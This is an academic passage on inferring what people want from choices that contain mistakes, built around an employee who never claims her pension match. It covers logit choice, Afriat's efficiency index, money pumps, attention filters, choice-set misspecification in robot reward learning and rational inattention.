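A losing player, by contrast, has plainly made a mistake. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, discusses the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to the program AlphaGo. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. A better move was available and would have taken no more effort to play. If we assume Lee was a perfect optimiser, we must infer that he wanted to lose, or at least did not mind losing. Russell thinks it more reasonable to infer that Lee wanted to win but could not always work out the right move.

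Russell makes the same point about chess in a later article, *If We Succeed* (2022). A machine that watches a player make a losing move and assumes perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose". The analyst has good outside evidence against this inference, because people who enter championships usually want to win them. The employee's wages are similar evidence that she wants money, though weaker, because she might also enjoy her job.

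### Acting on the inference

These errors matter most when someone uses the inferred preferences to decide what to do for the agent. Russell proposes that AI systems should learn what people want, partly from their behaviour, and then help them get it. A system that inferred from Lee's losing move that he wanted to lose would help him do so.

An employer or a government planner can make a similar mistake. Suppose the employer is deciding whether to enrol the employee in the plan automatically, so that she gets the match without filling in the form. Leaving aside the interest and the phone calls, the effect on her depends on which explanation the employer accepts:

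| What the employer infers | Estimated effect of enrolling her |
|---|---|
| Money is worth nothing to her | None |
| She values money, but filling in the form would cost her the equivalent of $600 | She gains $507 |
| She values money, but staying out of the plan is worth $600 to her | She loses $93 |

All three explanations fit her behaviour and treat her as a perfect optimiser, but enrolling her would be pointless under one, helpful under another and harmful under the third. An employer who accepted the first explanation might not spend even $5 on telling her about the match. A financial adviser who accepted it might see no harm in moving her savings into a fund with higher fees.

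The mistake is also hard to correct, because an adviser who is certain that the employee optimises cannot count anything she does as evidence that she erred. Suppose a colleague explains the match to her and she signs up the same day, annoyed about the years she missed. The adviser would have to conclude that her tastes had changed that day or that the hidden cost had disappeared.

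## Allowing for errors without explaining them

The simplest way to relax the perfect-optimiser model is to allow for mistakes without saying what causes them. The analyst can assume that the employee usually picks the better option but sometimes slips at random, or can allow that her choices may fall short of the best option and measure by how much. Neither approach requires a theory of her psychology, so an analyst can apply either to almost any record of choices.

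### The logit choice rule

People do not always make the same choice when they face the same options. Economists developed random utility models to describe this. In these models, the utility of each option has a fixed part and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next, and the agent picks the option with the highest total each time. A commuter who slightly prefers the train to the bus will still take the bus whenever the random part favours it by enough.

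The logit choice rule is the best-known version. It follows if the random parts are independent of one another and come from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that the agent picks an option is then proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the fixed part of the option's utility and β is the rationality parameter. With only two options, she picks the worse one with probability

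1 / (1 + exp(β × d))

where d is the difference between their utilities. Suppose β is 1. If the train is better by one unit, the commuter takes the bus on 27 per cent of days. If the train is better by three units, she takes the bus on only 5 per cent of days.

Computer scientists also use this rule, which they call softmax or Boltzmann rationality. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, describes how the parameter ranges from zero, where the agent chooses at random, to the other extreme, where it maximises perfectly.

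The rule leaves open whether the commuter ever makes a mistake. The random part could be a lapse of attention, a passing mood, or rain that the analyst did not record. If it is a mood, she always takes the option she likes best that day. An analyst who uses the rule to allow for errors has to assume that only the fixed part reflects what the commuter wants.

### Twenty-six misses in a row

For the employee, let k be the rationality parameter multiplied by the value of a dollar to her. Leaving aside interest and paperwork, she is $19.50 better off on each payday if she claims the match. The chance that she leaves it is therefore

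1 / (1 + exp(19.5k))

If k is 0.1, she fails to take the money on 12.5 per cent of paydays, or about three times a year. This could describe someone who has to re-enter her contribution each payday and occasionally forgets. An analyst who saw three misses in 26 would estimate k at about 0.1 and sensibly conclude that she values money but makes occasional mistakes.

But the employee in the worked case misses all 26. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is the chance of a single miss raised to the 26th power:

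| k | Chance of leaving $19.50 on one payday | Chance of leaving it on all 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (she likes money) | 12.5 per cent | About 3 in 10^24 |
| 0 (she is indifferent, or chooses at random) | 50 per cent | About 1.5 in 10^8 |
| −0.1 (she dislikes money) | 87.5 per cent | About 3 per cent |

Her record is about 10^22 times more likely if she dislikes money (a k of −0.1) than if she likes it equally strongly (a k of 0.1). Suppose the analyst began by believing that only one employee in a million had a k of −0.1 and that everyone else had a k of 0.1. After 26 misses, the analyst would be all but certain that she disliked money. A stronger dislike fits even better: the chance of 26 misses is 93 per cent at a k of −0.3 and keeps rising towards 100 per cent as k falls, so there is no best estimate of k.

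Allowing for random error makes the conclusion stranger. A perfect optimiser who is indifferent to money might never claim the match, but under the logit rule an indifferent person claims it about half the time, so 26 misses are strong evidence against indifference too. The analyst must conclude that she wants to avoid the money, or add a hidden cost of more than $19.50 per payday, which is where the perfect-optimiser model had already led.

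### Errors that repeat

This result comes partly from assuming that errors are independent. Multiplying the 26 chances together is valid only if a miss in March has no bearing on whether she misses again in April. But most things that would make her miss one payday would also make her miss the next. If she has never heard of the match, for example, she will miss it every time.

Suppose that 20 per cent of employees, whatever their tastes, face some lasting obstacle that makes them miss every payday, and that the rest follow the logit rule. The chance of 26 misses is then 20 per cent for an employee with a k of 0.1 and about 23 per cent for one with a k of −0.1. A record of 26 misses is now almost no evidence of whether an employee likes money. The analyst can use other evidence instead, for example that she works for wages.

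Treating the year as a single choice about $507 does not avoid the problem, even though there are then no errors to multiply. With a k of 0.1, the chance of leaving $507 unclaimed in a single choice is about 1 in 10^22, and the comparison between liking and disliking money comes out exactly as before. Under the logit rule, errors become exponentially rarer as the stakes rise, so one large error is as hard to reconcile with liking money as many small ones. The effect of a lasting obstacle need not depend on the stakes in this way, since an employee who has never heard of the match will miss $507 as easily as $5.

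Evans and colleagues make a similar criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random errors. Their example is someone who smokes every day and regrets it. Random error might explain an occasional cigarette, but a daily habit that the smoker regrets is a systematic error, and a program that allows only for random errors will infer that the smoker wants to smoke.

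### Carelessness and indifference

A further problem is that the employee's choices depend only on k, not on the two numbers multiplied to get it. If k is 0.1, she might be a careful person with a rationality parameter of 1, to whom a dollar is worth 0.1 units of utility, or a careless person with a rationality parameter of 0.1, to whom a dollar is worth a whole unit. The two would behave identically whether the match was $1 or $1,000, so no amount of data about choices between sums of money would distinguish them. If k is zero, she may not care about money at all, or she may care a great deal but choose at random.

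When k is negative, the analyst has to decide which of the two numbers is negative. Analysts normally assume that the rationality parameter cannot be negative, so a negative k appears to show that the agent dislikes money. But k would also be negative for an agent who wanted money and systematically did the opposite of what she wanted.

Economists can often accept this, because they mainly want to know what one thing is worth relative to another. Suppose an employee's choices among jobs give a k of 0.1 for each dollar of pay and 1.6 for each hour of free time. Both figures contain the same rationality parameter, so it cancels out when the economist divides 1.6 by 0.1 and finds that an hour of free time is worth $16 to the employee. This only works if the errors are random. If a lasting obstacle has distorted the estimate for money, the ratio will be wrong too.

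### Fixing the parameter from other choices

The analyst could try to estimate how careful she is from her other choices. Suppose she picks the cheaper of two identical jars of coffee 90 times out of 100 when the price difference is $2. This gives a k of about 1.1 per dollar. If she were equally reliable about the match, her chance of missing it on a single payday would be about 5 in 10 billion, and her chance of missing it on all 26 would be about 1 in 10^242.

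The analyst who fixes k in this way no longer has to conclude that she dislikes money. The tiny probability shows that the model is wrong, because whatever keeps her from the match is not the kind of slip she makes in the supermarket. This is useful, but it does not show what the obstacle is.

An analyst who assumes only that she is as careful about the plan as she is about coffee, and lets a dollar of match money have its own value to her, must again conclude that she cares about the price of coffee but wants to avoid money from her employer. She may not be as careful about the plan, though, because the supermarket displays the two prices side by side, whereas the plan's rules may be in a booklet she has not opened.

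Evans and colleagues jointly estimate the noise parameter, the utility function, and the agent's beliefs and biases. In their model too, doubling every utility and halving the noise parameter would leave the agent's choices unchanged. They set limits in advance on how large each quantity can be, and must rely partly on these limits to distinguish carelessness from indifference.

### Afriat's theorem

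The analyst can measure how far the agent's choices are from those of a perfect optimiser, instead of giving each error a probability. The most common method builds on Afriat's 1967 theorem, which sets out exactly when a list of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain the theorem. One basket of goods is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting basket if at least one rejected basket in the chain was strictly cheaper than the one she bought instead. According to the theorem, purchases fit some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good if and only if they satisfy this axiom. Requiring utility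 to rise excludes a function that gives every basket the same number, which would fit any purchases, just as the reward of zero fits any behaviour.

To apply the theorem, the analyst looks for a utility score u for each purchase and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, these have to satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of s − cost of t, both at the prices when she bought t)

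A basket she passed over can be better than the one she bought only if it cost more, and better by no more than the extra dollars were worth to her. A computer can quickly check whether even a long list of purchases meets this condition.

The bread-and-cheese shopper fails this test because in each week she spent $10 when the other week's basket would have cost $8. The first week therefore requires u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1), and the second requires u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible if an extra dollar is worth anything to her.

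### The efficiency index

A shopper who fails the test may have made only a small mistake, so Afriat later proposed a way to measure how badly she fails. His critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction by which the analyst can multiply her budgets and still find no contradiction. If the analyst multiplies her $10 budgets by 0.8, the other week's $8 basket no longer costs less than her budget, and the contradiction disappears. Her score is 0.8, and a shopper who passes the test scores 1.

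Many researchers would say that she wasted 20 per cent of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this interpretation is usually unjustified, and found at least 70 empirical papers that use the index. Wasting money means paying more than necessary for some result, and that result cannot be the shopper's utility, because no utility function fits her choices.

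Echenique shows that treating the result as the goods the consumer took home does not work either. Suppose she spends $100 in each of two periods. The first basket would have cost $80 at the second period's prices, and the second would have cost $50 at the first period's prices. Her score is 0.8, but swapping the order of her purchases would have saved her $70 out of $200, or 35 per cent.

Echenique prefers a more careful wording, which he credits to Matthew Polisson and John Quah. A score of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the consumer could never have done better than she did while spending 20 per cent less. It also means that, under any utility function, she could have done as well for almost 20 per cent less on at least one occasion. The index therefore measures her worst occasion under the utility function most favourable to her. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability,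 and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on this basis and treats its interpretation as unproblematic. The paper also mentions a more psychological reading, in which the consumer cannot tell similar baskets apart.

Because the index depends on the worst occasion, it can hide large differences in how often people err. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes and make ten purchases. Alice acts on one set nine times out of ten, while Bob switches every time. Both score 0.8, although Alice behaves much more like someone with fixed preferences.

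### The employee's score

By analogy, the average loss of 1.6 per cent of pay corresponds to an efficiency of 0.984, and the 1.5 per cent loss in the worked case to 0.985. Both scores look very good compared with the shopper's 0.8.

This is only an analogy, because Afriat's index would not detect her loss. The index treats whatever a shopper spent as her budget. The employee never receives the $507, so it is not in her budget, and she could score a perfect 1 if she spent the rest of her pay consistently. To calculate 0.985, the analyst has to know the rules of her pension plan.

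The word "waste" suits the employee's case better than the shopper's, however. Afriat first developed the idea of cost efficiency for production, where the analyst can observe how much a firm produces and ask whether it could have produced the same amount at lower cost. Similarly, the employee could have had the same cash outside her account and more money in it. But *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) finds the index's definition ambiguous when money counts among the things a consumer can keep, and reports separate results for two readings, one in which she forgoes wealth she could have had and one in which she fails to notice small differences.

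The analyst also has to choose the period over which to measure losses. An employee who missed only one payday would lose $19.50 over the year, or 0.06 per cent of her pay. If the analyst scored each payday separately and reported the worst, as Afriat's index does, this employee would score 0.985, the same as the employee who missed all 26.

An analyst could use the size of the loss to revise the inference about her values. Suppose she accepts any outcome within $600 a year of the best one. Missing $507 is then consistent with valuing match money as highly as her wages. If she accepts only outcomes within $400 of the best, a dollar of match money can be worth at most about 79 cents of wages to her. A generous tolerance avoids the strange conclusion that she does not value money, but it also makes her smaller choices less informative. An employee who tolerates a loss of $600 might also turn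 down a $500 bonus that she wanted, so the analyst could infer very little from such choices.

The size of the loss still helps an employer decide whether the problem deserves attention. But the loss is $507 whether she does not know about the match, keeps putting off the form or hates paperwork. A letter explaining the match might help in the first case and would probably do nothing in the last.

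### Money pumps

Another way to measure inconsistency is by how much money someone else could make from it. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, imagine an arbitrageur who knows what a consumer will buy and supplies it to her at the going price. The arbitrageur buys the same baskets in a cheaper order and keeps the difference.

He sells the bread-and-cheese shopper the first basket for $10 in week 1 and buys the second for $8. In week 2 he sells her the second basket for $10 and buys the first for $8. He has bought exactly what he sold and made $4. The total money pump is the most he could make by reordering all her purchases in this way.

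Lanier and colleagues prove that this amount equals two other measures of how far she is from optimising, each calculated with the utility function that makes it smallest. The first is how much she overpaid for the total utility she got from her purchases. The second is how much utility she wasted, assuming every dollar is worth the same to her.

The money pump gives a lower bound on wasted utility, because the shopper could have bought the baskets in the arbitrageur's order herself. She would have had the same food and $4 more, so she wasted at least $4 whatever her tastes. Once the baskets are in the cheapest order, no reordering saves money, and purchases with that property always fit some utility function. Under that utility function, she wasted exactly $4.

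This test is stricter than Afriat's, because it requires a dollar to be worth the same to the consumer on every occasion. She can satisfy the Generalised Axiom and still lose money to the arbitrageur. Lanier and colleagues therefore also consider an arbitrageur who must not lose money in any round, and show that he can profit only from consumers who violate the axiom.

A money pump normally measures how much a consumer loses, not what she wants, but Lanier and colleagues identify an exception. Suppose the prices she has in mind have the same distribution as the true prices but don't always match them at the time of purchase, perhaps because she is using last month's prices. If she otherwise optimises, the utility function that minimises her waste gets closer to her true one as the analyst observes more purchases. To recover her preferences this way, the analyst must assume a particular cause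 for her mistakes.

That cause would not explain the employee's behaviour. Her employer adds 50 cents to each dollar on every payday, so an old figure would still be correct, and she would claim the match if she relied on it. An arbitrageur could not make money by reordering her choices either, because all 26 paydays are the same, so her total money pump is zero even though she loses $507.

### Bounded arbitrage

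Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proves a more general link between sure gains and distance from rationality. He starts from Bruno de Finetti's theorem about someone who names prices at which she will buy or sell bets. Either another person can combine the bets to make a sure profit from her, or her prices match the bets' average payments under some set of probabilities.

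Suppose she will trade a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow at 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry at 45 cents. Someone who sells her both collects $1.05 and pays out exactly $1, for a sure profit of 5 cents. Her prices are also 5 cents away from fitting a set of probabilities, since she could lower the first to 55 cents and leave the second alone. Nascimento shows that nobody can make a sure profit of more than ε from her if and only if her prices are within a total distance of ε of prices that fit some set of probabilities. The result requires a limit on the size of each bet, here $1, because otherwise someone could repeat even a tiny profit without end.

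He extends the idea to choices that vary from one occasion to the next. In the random utility model he uses, an agent has several possible rankings of the options and acts on one of them at random each time she chooses. He takes an example from Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter with four options, A, B, C and D. The agent is equally likely to pick each available option when choosing from any two or from all four. When choosing from three, she picks the alphabetically first 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent.

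No mixture of rankings can produce this pattern, because A would have to rank above B but below both C and D −5 per cent of the time. To get this figure, start with the 50 per cent of the time that A beats B. Subtract the 40 per cent in which A beats both B and C, and the 40 per cent in which it beats both B and D, then add back the 25 per cent in which it beats all three. But Nascimento finds a mixture of rankings whose predictions differ from the agent's choice probabilities by a total of only 0.1 across all sets of options. He shows that the agent's choices come this close to the model exactly when they satisfy a slightly relaxed version of the condition for a perfect fit, which he interprets as a limit on arbitrage.

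In a related version, the analyst divides the agent's behaviour into a share that the random utility model explains and a residual. Nascimento describes the residual as unstructured because the model does not explain it.

The employee's residual depends on which rankings the analyst allows. If the analyst allows her to rank leaving the match above claiming it, the model explains all 26 misses and there is no residual. If the analyst requires her to rank more money above less, all 26 misses are residual. On that assumption she makes the wrong choice every payday, even though she collects 98.5 per cent of the money.

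## Agents that do not notice the opportunity or misjudge it

An employee may like money and still miss the match because she has never heard of it, or because she wrongly believes she could not withdraw her contributions until she retires. An analyst can still assume she picks the best option she knows of, but must then find out which options she knows of and what she believes about them. Her choices alone are a poor guide to this. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the problem that standard choice data do not separate what people want from what they perceive.

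### What a choice reveals when some options went unseen

In marketing research, a person's consideration set is the set of options she actually compares. Someone shopping online for a kettle may look only at the first page of results and buy the one she likes best. We can infer from her purchase that she prefers that kettle to the others on the page, but not how she would rank it against the kettles on the second page.

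If the analyst can assume any consideration set, she can infer nothing about preferences from choices, because the agent might always have seen only the option he took. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, therefore assume that removing an option the agent overlooks does not change which options he considers. They call attention with this property an attention filter. The property holds for a shopper who does not know that he is overlooking anything, because he cannot notice when an overlooked option is removed. It also holds for someone who looks only at the three cheapest offers, or who weighs the effort of inspecting each option against the likely benefit. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing a box that the shopper overlooked may reveal the one behind it.

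This restriction is enough to recover some preferences. Suppose a shopper buys oats when the shop has oats, muesli and bran, but buys muesli when only the bran has run out. Removing the bran changed her choice, so she must have noticed it when it was there. She chose oats anyway, so she prefers oats to bran. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their model, choices reveal no preferences beyond those that follow from inferences of this kind and chains of them.

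These inferences can contradict the usual ones. In one of their examples, with cereals in place of the unnamed products, a shop has two aisles that each hold two products, and the shopper visits only the first aisle. Bran and oats go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Muesli and bran come in boxes too big to share an aisle. Granola goes in the first aisle only if there is room once everything else is on display. The shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then bran, but the analyst sees only what is in stock and what she buys.

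| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| Bran, oats, muesli, granola | Bran, oats | Oats |
| Oats, muesli, granola | Oats, muesli | Muesli |
| Muesli, granola | Muesli, granola | Granola |
| Bran, muesli | Bran | Bran |

A shopper never buys muesli when bran is in stock, but sometimes buys bran when muesli is in stock. The perfect-optimiser model implies that she prefers bran. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for judging what is better for people without assuming a choice model, and it gives the same answer.

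The first three rows of the table show the opposite. She switched from oats to muesli when the bran was no longer available, so she prefers oats to bran. She then switched from muesli to granola when the oats were no longer available, so she prefers muesli to oats. She therefore prefers muesli to bran, and cannot have seen the muesli when she bought bran in the last row. An analyst could also find evidence against the model itself, because no ranking combined with an attention filter could explain her purchases if these comparisons ran in a circle.

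An analyst cannot draw this inference from the employee's record, because her choice never changes. She stays out of the plan when the match is available, and would presumably stay out if her employer abolished the match. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies nothing when choices are perfectly consistent, since the analyst can attribute them entirely to preference or entirely to inattention.

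One remedy they discuss is to assume more about attention, for example that the agent always considers at least two options. Since the employee has only two options, this would settle her case only by assuming that she noticed the match. They also suggest collecting evidence about attention itself, such as eye movements or online tracking data. If her employer's records showed that she had spent ten minutes on the web page about the match, the analyst would have good reason to think she had considered it.

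### When the analyst gets the options wrong

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design robots to infer what people want. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she does not notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

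Freedman and colleagues call the options a person could have chosen her choice set, and they ran simulations to see what happens when a robot assumes the wrong one. A simulated person demonstrates a route across a grid that contains lava, choosing the best route in her set. The robot estimates her reward function with the logit rule, but assumes that she chose from a different set of routes. It then plans its own route. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her true choice set.

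The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the robot often did just as well with the wrong set. The averages differed widely, however:

| Error in the robot's assumed set | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets include the best route, but each also has routes that the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| The robot's set has all her routes, plus a best route that she lacks | 0.23 | 1.64 |
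| The robot's set has a best route that she lacks, and omits some of hers | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The third type can do so much harm because the route she chose may be the worst one in the robot's set. Suppose she knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot does not know about the route she avoided and thinks she turned down several shorter routes with less lava, it will infer that she likes both distance and lava. This mechanism is more informative than the exact figures. The high average comes from a few very bad results among only 24 trials, and the researchers drew most of the choice sets at random.

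Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes this worst case less likely. But that advice fails in the employee's case if she has never heard of the match. Her own choice set then contains only one option, which is to stay out of the plan. The analyst assumes a larger set, which contains that option and a better one. Although this set omits nothing she could have chosen, her choice is the worst option in it, so the analyst infers that she dislikes money.

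The analyst could also add the option of asking for $19.50 less pay each payday, which an employee who disliked money should prefer. The employee doesn't do this either. With this option included, the logit rule makes her 26 misses equally likely whether she likes money (a k of 0.1) or dislikes it just as much (a k of −0.1). But indifference to money fits her record better than either, so the analyst would still reach a wrong conclusion, though a different one.

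### One fact behind 26 misses

The analyst can avoid this error by treating ignorance as one of the lasting obstacles that could explain every miss at once. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the employee never learnt of the match, whatever her tastes, the probability of her record is at least 0.3 even if she loves money.

This limits how much the analyst can infer about her tastes from the record. No explanation can give the record a probability above 1, so the record can favour a dislike of money over a liking for it by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. If the analyst initially thought that one employee in a million disliked money, the 26 misses can raise the probability that she does to only about three in a million. Even if the chance of ignorance were only 1 per cent, that probability could not rise above about one in 10,000.

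The calculation does not show that she is ignorant. An analyst who was sure she liked money, and who considered only ignorance and random slips, would be almost certain that she had never heard of the match. That would be overconfident, because she might have been putting off the form. The calculation also assumes that people who like money are as likely to be ignorant of the match as people who do not. If people who like money take more trouble to find out about it, as they may, her ignorance would be weak evidence that she does not like money.

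### Whether to read the leaflet

People have some choice about what they find out. Suppose a benefits leaflet arrives with the employee's payslip. She thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of showing her how to gain $507, and that otherwise it will be useless. Reading it is therefore worth about $25 to her. If the time it takes is worth $30 to her, she is right to throw it away, even though she values every dollar fully.

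The analyst sees a sure gain of $507 because he or she knows what the leaflet contains. For the agent, reading it was a gamble with an expected loss of about $5. She would have read it if she had thought the chance of gaining $507 was above 5.9 per cent ($30 divided by $507). Her decision not to read it is therefore evidence about her beliefs and the value of her time, but not evidence that she undervalues money.

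This explanation works only if the numbers are plausible. At the employee's wage of $16.25 an hour, $30 is nearly two hours' pay, and two hours is a long time to spend on a leaflet. If reading it took her half an hour, she would be right to skip it only if she thought the chance was below 1.6 per cent. If she also counts the $2,028 she would gain over four more years of work, a 5 per cent chance of that gain is worth about $101, so she should read the leaflet even if it takes her two hours.

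Her beliefs might also be wrong. She puts the chance that a benefits leaflet contains something this valuable at 5 per cent. If most of them do, she has misjudged the opportunity, much as a gambler does who thinks that red is due after a run of black. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, distinguish frictions, such as the cost of searching for information, from mental gaps, such as mistaken beliefs or failing to have a relevant fact in mind. They point out that most research on consumers who fail to use available information does not separate the two. An employer who wants to help could reduce the friction with a shorter leaflet, but that would do little for an employee who is convinced that such leaflets are never worth opening. Neither a shorter leaflet nor a corrected belief about leaflets is enough for someone who knows all the rules but does not work out what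 they imply.

### Rational inattention

In the leaflet example, the employee learns either everything or nothing. The economist Christopher Sims developed a more flexible approach called rational inattention, in which the agent decides how much to learn and about what. Mackowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt, in *Rational Inattention*, describe it as a bridge between classical and behavioural economics. People cannot process all the available information, but they make the best use of the capacity they have.

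*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2011) applies Sims's approach to choices from a list, such as an employer deciding which of several candidates to hire. The model subtracts λ from the agent's payoff for each unit by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. The deduction is therefore larger when she settles an evenly balanced question than when she settles one whose answer she almost knows.

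Matějka and McKay show that she then chooses option i with probability

P(i) = p(i) × exp(v(i) / λ) ÷ the sum of p(j) × exp(v(j) / λ) over all options j

Here v(i) is the option's true payoff, and p(i) is her average probability of choosing it across all the situations she considers possible. She settles these averages when she decides what to learn, so they depend on her prior beliefs. If all the options look alike to her beforehand, the p terms cancel and leave the ordinary logit rule, with 1/λ as the rationality parameter. If an option looks unpromising beforehand, its p is low, and she will often pass it over even when its true payoff is high.

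Under this formula, unlike under the ordinary logit rule, duplicating an option does not raise the total probability of choosing it or its copy. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or the bus, and the bus company adds a second, identical bus. Under the logit rule, her chance of going by bus rises from a half to two thirds. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* predicts that she will treat the two buses as a single option.

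The formula can be applied to the employee's decision for the year. If the match exists, claiming it gains her $439 after interest and the value of her time. If it does not exist, she spends $68 in interest and time for nothing. Suppose that λ is $100, which means that finding the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question costs her about $69. Under the ordinary logit rule with the same sensitivity to money, she would miss a real match only 1.2 per cent of the time. Under rational inattention, the chance depends on what she believes before she looks:

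| Her prior belief that such a match exists | Chance that she misses a real match |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Below about 0.6 per cent | 100 per cent |

She values money equally in all three cases. In the last one she does not look into the match, so one decision explains all 26 misses. Under rational inattention, unlike the ordinary logit rule, large mistakes can be common if the agent expected little to be at stake. For the same reason, a more generous match would not change her behaviour unless she came to expect it.

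### What employees knew about their health plans

Researchers can sometimes measure what people know instead of guessing. For *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, Handel and Kolstad (2013) surveyed staff at a firm with about 55,000 American employees and linked the answers to the respondents' medical claims and choices of health plan.

The firm offered two main plans, which gave access to the same doctors and treatments. One covered the full cost of treatment by doctors in its network. The other had a high deductible, but the employer paid into a savings account for anyone who chose it. A family that needed no treatment gained $3,750 by choosing the high-deductible plan, while a family with very large medical bills lost at most $2,500. Only 11 per cent of employees chose the high-deductible plan in 2011, but Handel and Kolstad calculated that about 60 per cent of employees would have been better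 off in it if they had made typical use of the savings account's tax benefits, or 35 per cent if they had not used them.

Families could lose money by switching, so this was not a missed arbitrage. Risk aversion could therefore explain their choices, but it would have to be extreme. In a model that allows no other explanation, the average employee would only just accept a coin toss to win $1,000 or lose $367. About half of the employees earned at least $125,000 a year.

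The survey suggested other explanations. The researchers sent it to 4,500 employees, of whom 1,661 replied, and weighted the answers to match the actual mix of plans. Only 35 per cent knew that the two plans gave access to the same doctors, while 12 per cent thought that the comprehensive plan offered more and 47 per cent were not sure. Only 27 per cent could identify the deductible. Among those in the comprehensive plan, 29 per cent expected the high-deductible plan to involve more than 20 hours of administration, compared with 6 per cent of those who had already spent a year in the high-deductible plan.

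These beliefs were closely related to what people chose. The high-deductible plan attracted 23 per cent of those who knew that both plans offered the same doctors, 17 per cent of those who were unsure, and 6 per cent of those who thought that the comprehensive plan offered more. A similar share of each group, between 30 and 40 per cent, would have saved money in the high-deductible plan even without its tax benefits. According to the estimates, people who wrongly thought that the comprehensive plan offered more doctors gave up $2,267 more on average to stay in it than people who knew that the doctors were the same.

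Handel and Kolstad then estimated risk aversion again, allowing for what employees knew and how much hassle they expected. A person with no risk aversion would accept a coin toss to win $1,000 if the possible loss was no more than $1,000.

| What the model allows for | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion only | $367 |
| Risk aversion and inertia | $812 |
| Risk aversion, inertia, knowledge and expected hassle | $913 |

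Most of the change comes from inertia, the tendency to stay in last year's plan. The researchers estimated inertia without the survey, by comparing new employees with existing ones. The survey was still useful, because once they included its answers, the estimate of risk aversion hardly depended on how they modelled inertia.

These differences could affect policy. The firm withdrew the comprehensive plan in 2013, which exposed employees to more financial risk. Handel and Kolstad estimated that this extra risk would make employees worse off by an average of $511 under the first model, $148 under the second and $62 under the third. An employer who mistook ignorance for risk aversion would greatly overestimate the harm.

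Employees answered the survey a few months after choosing their plans, so some may have given answers that justified their choices. The firm's staff were also younger and better paid than the general population. Handel and Kolstad warn that with different plans, allowing for ignorance could raise estimates of risk aversion instead of lowering them. Even so, about two thirds of these well-paid employees were wrong or unsure about a basic fact that their employer had emphasised. That makes a 30 per cent chance that the employee in the worked case has never heard of the match look reasonable.

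### Can a cost of attention excuse anything?

If we put no upper limit on the cost of attention, we can use it to explain away as much as we could with the hidden cost in the perfect-optimiser model. If the employee ignores a leaflet worth $507, we can say that reading it was too much trouble, and we can say the same of a leaflet worth $50,000 by assuming a higher cost of attention.

This objection has a mathematical basis. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the analyst can choose the form of the information cost, rational inattention can produce the same choice probabilities as any model in a broad class of random utility models. The result holds for one given set of prior beliefs. An analyst who observes an agent with only one set of beliefs may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent's choices vary because of limited attention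 or because of tastes that change from day to day.

The theory is easier to test when the same agent faces several situations. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) provides a test of whether any cost of attention could explain an agent's behaviour. The test needs data on how often she picks each option under each true state of the world, for example how often she claims when there is a match and when there is not. It has two conditions. First, she must make good use of what she learns, so that she could not do better by consistently replacing one of her actions with another. Second, she must be unable to gain by rearranging her attention across situations.

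Suppose an employee encounters two benefit schemes, one worth $50 and the other worth $500, and each is equally likely to be open to her. When the smaller scheme is open, she checks it carefully and claims it 90 per cent of the time. When the larger one is open, she only glances at it and claims it 30 per cent of the time. If both are open, she gains $195 on average, $45 from the smaller and $150 from the larger. If she had glanced at the smaller scheme and checked the larger one carefully, she would have gained $15 and $450, or $465 on average. Both approaches take one careful check and one glance, so they require the same effort. If she wants money, the effort of checking therefore cannot explain what she did, however great that effort is.

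Caplin and Dean also ran experiments that produced the kind of data the test needs. In simple cases, their subjects adjusted their attention to the rewards as the theory predicts. Caplin and Dean show that even when choice data pass the test, they can only narrow down the cost of attention, not determine it exactly.

The employee's record is not enough for this test, because it covers only one match and one response. The analyst would need to see how she, or people like her, behaved when the match was larger or smaller. A simpler check is to explain the match to her, because the effort of finding out about it can no longer deter her once she knows.

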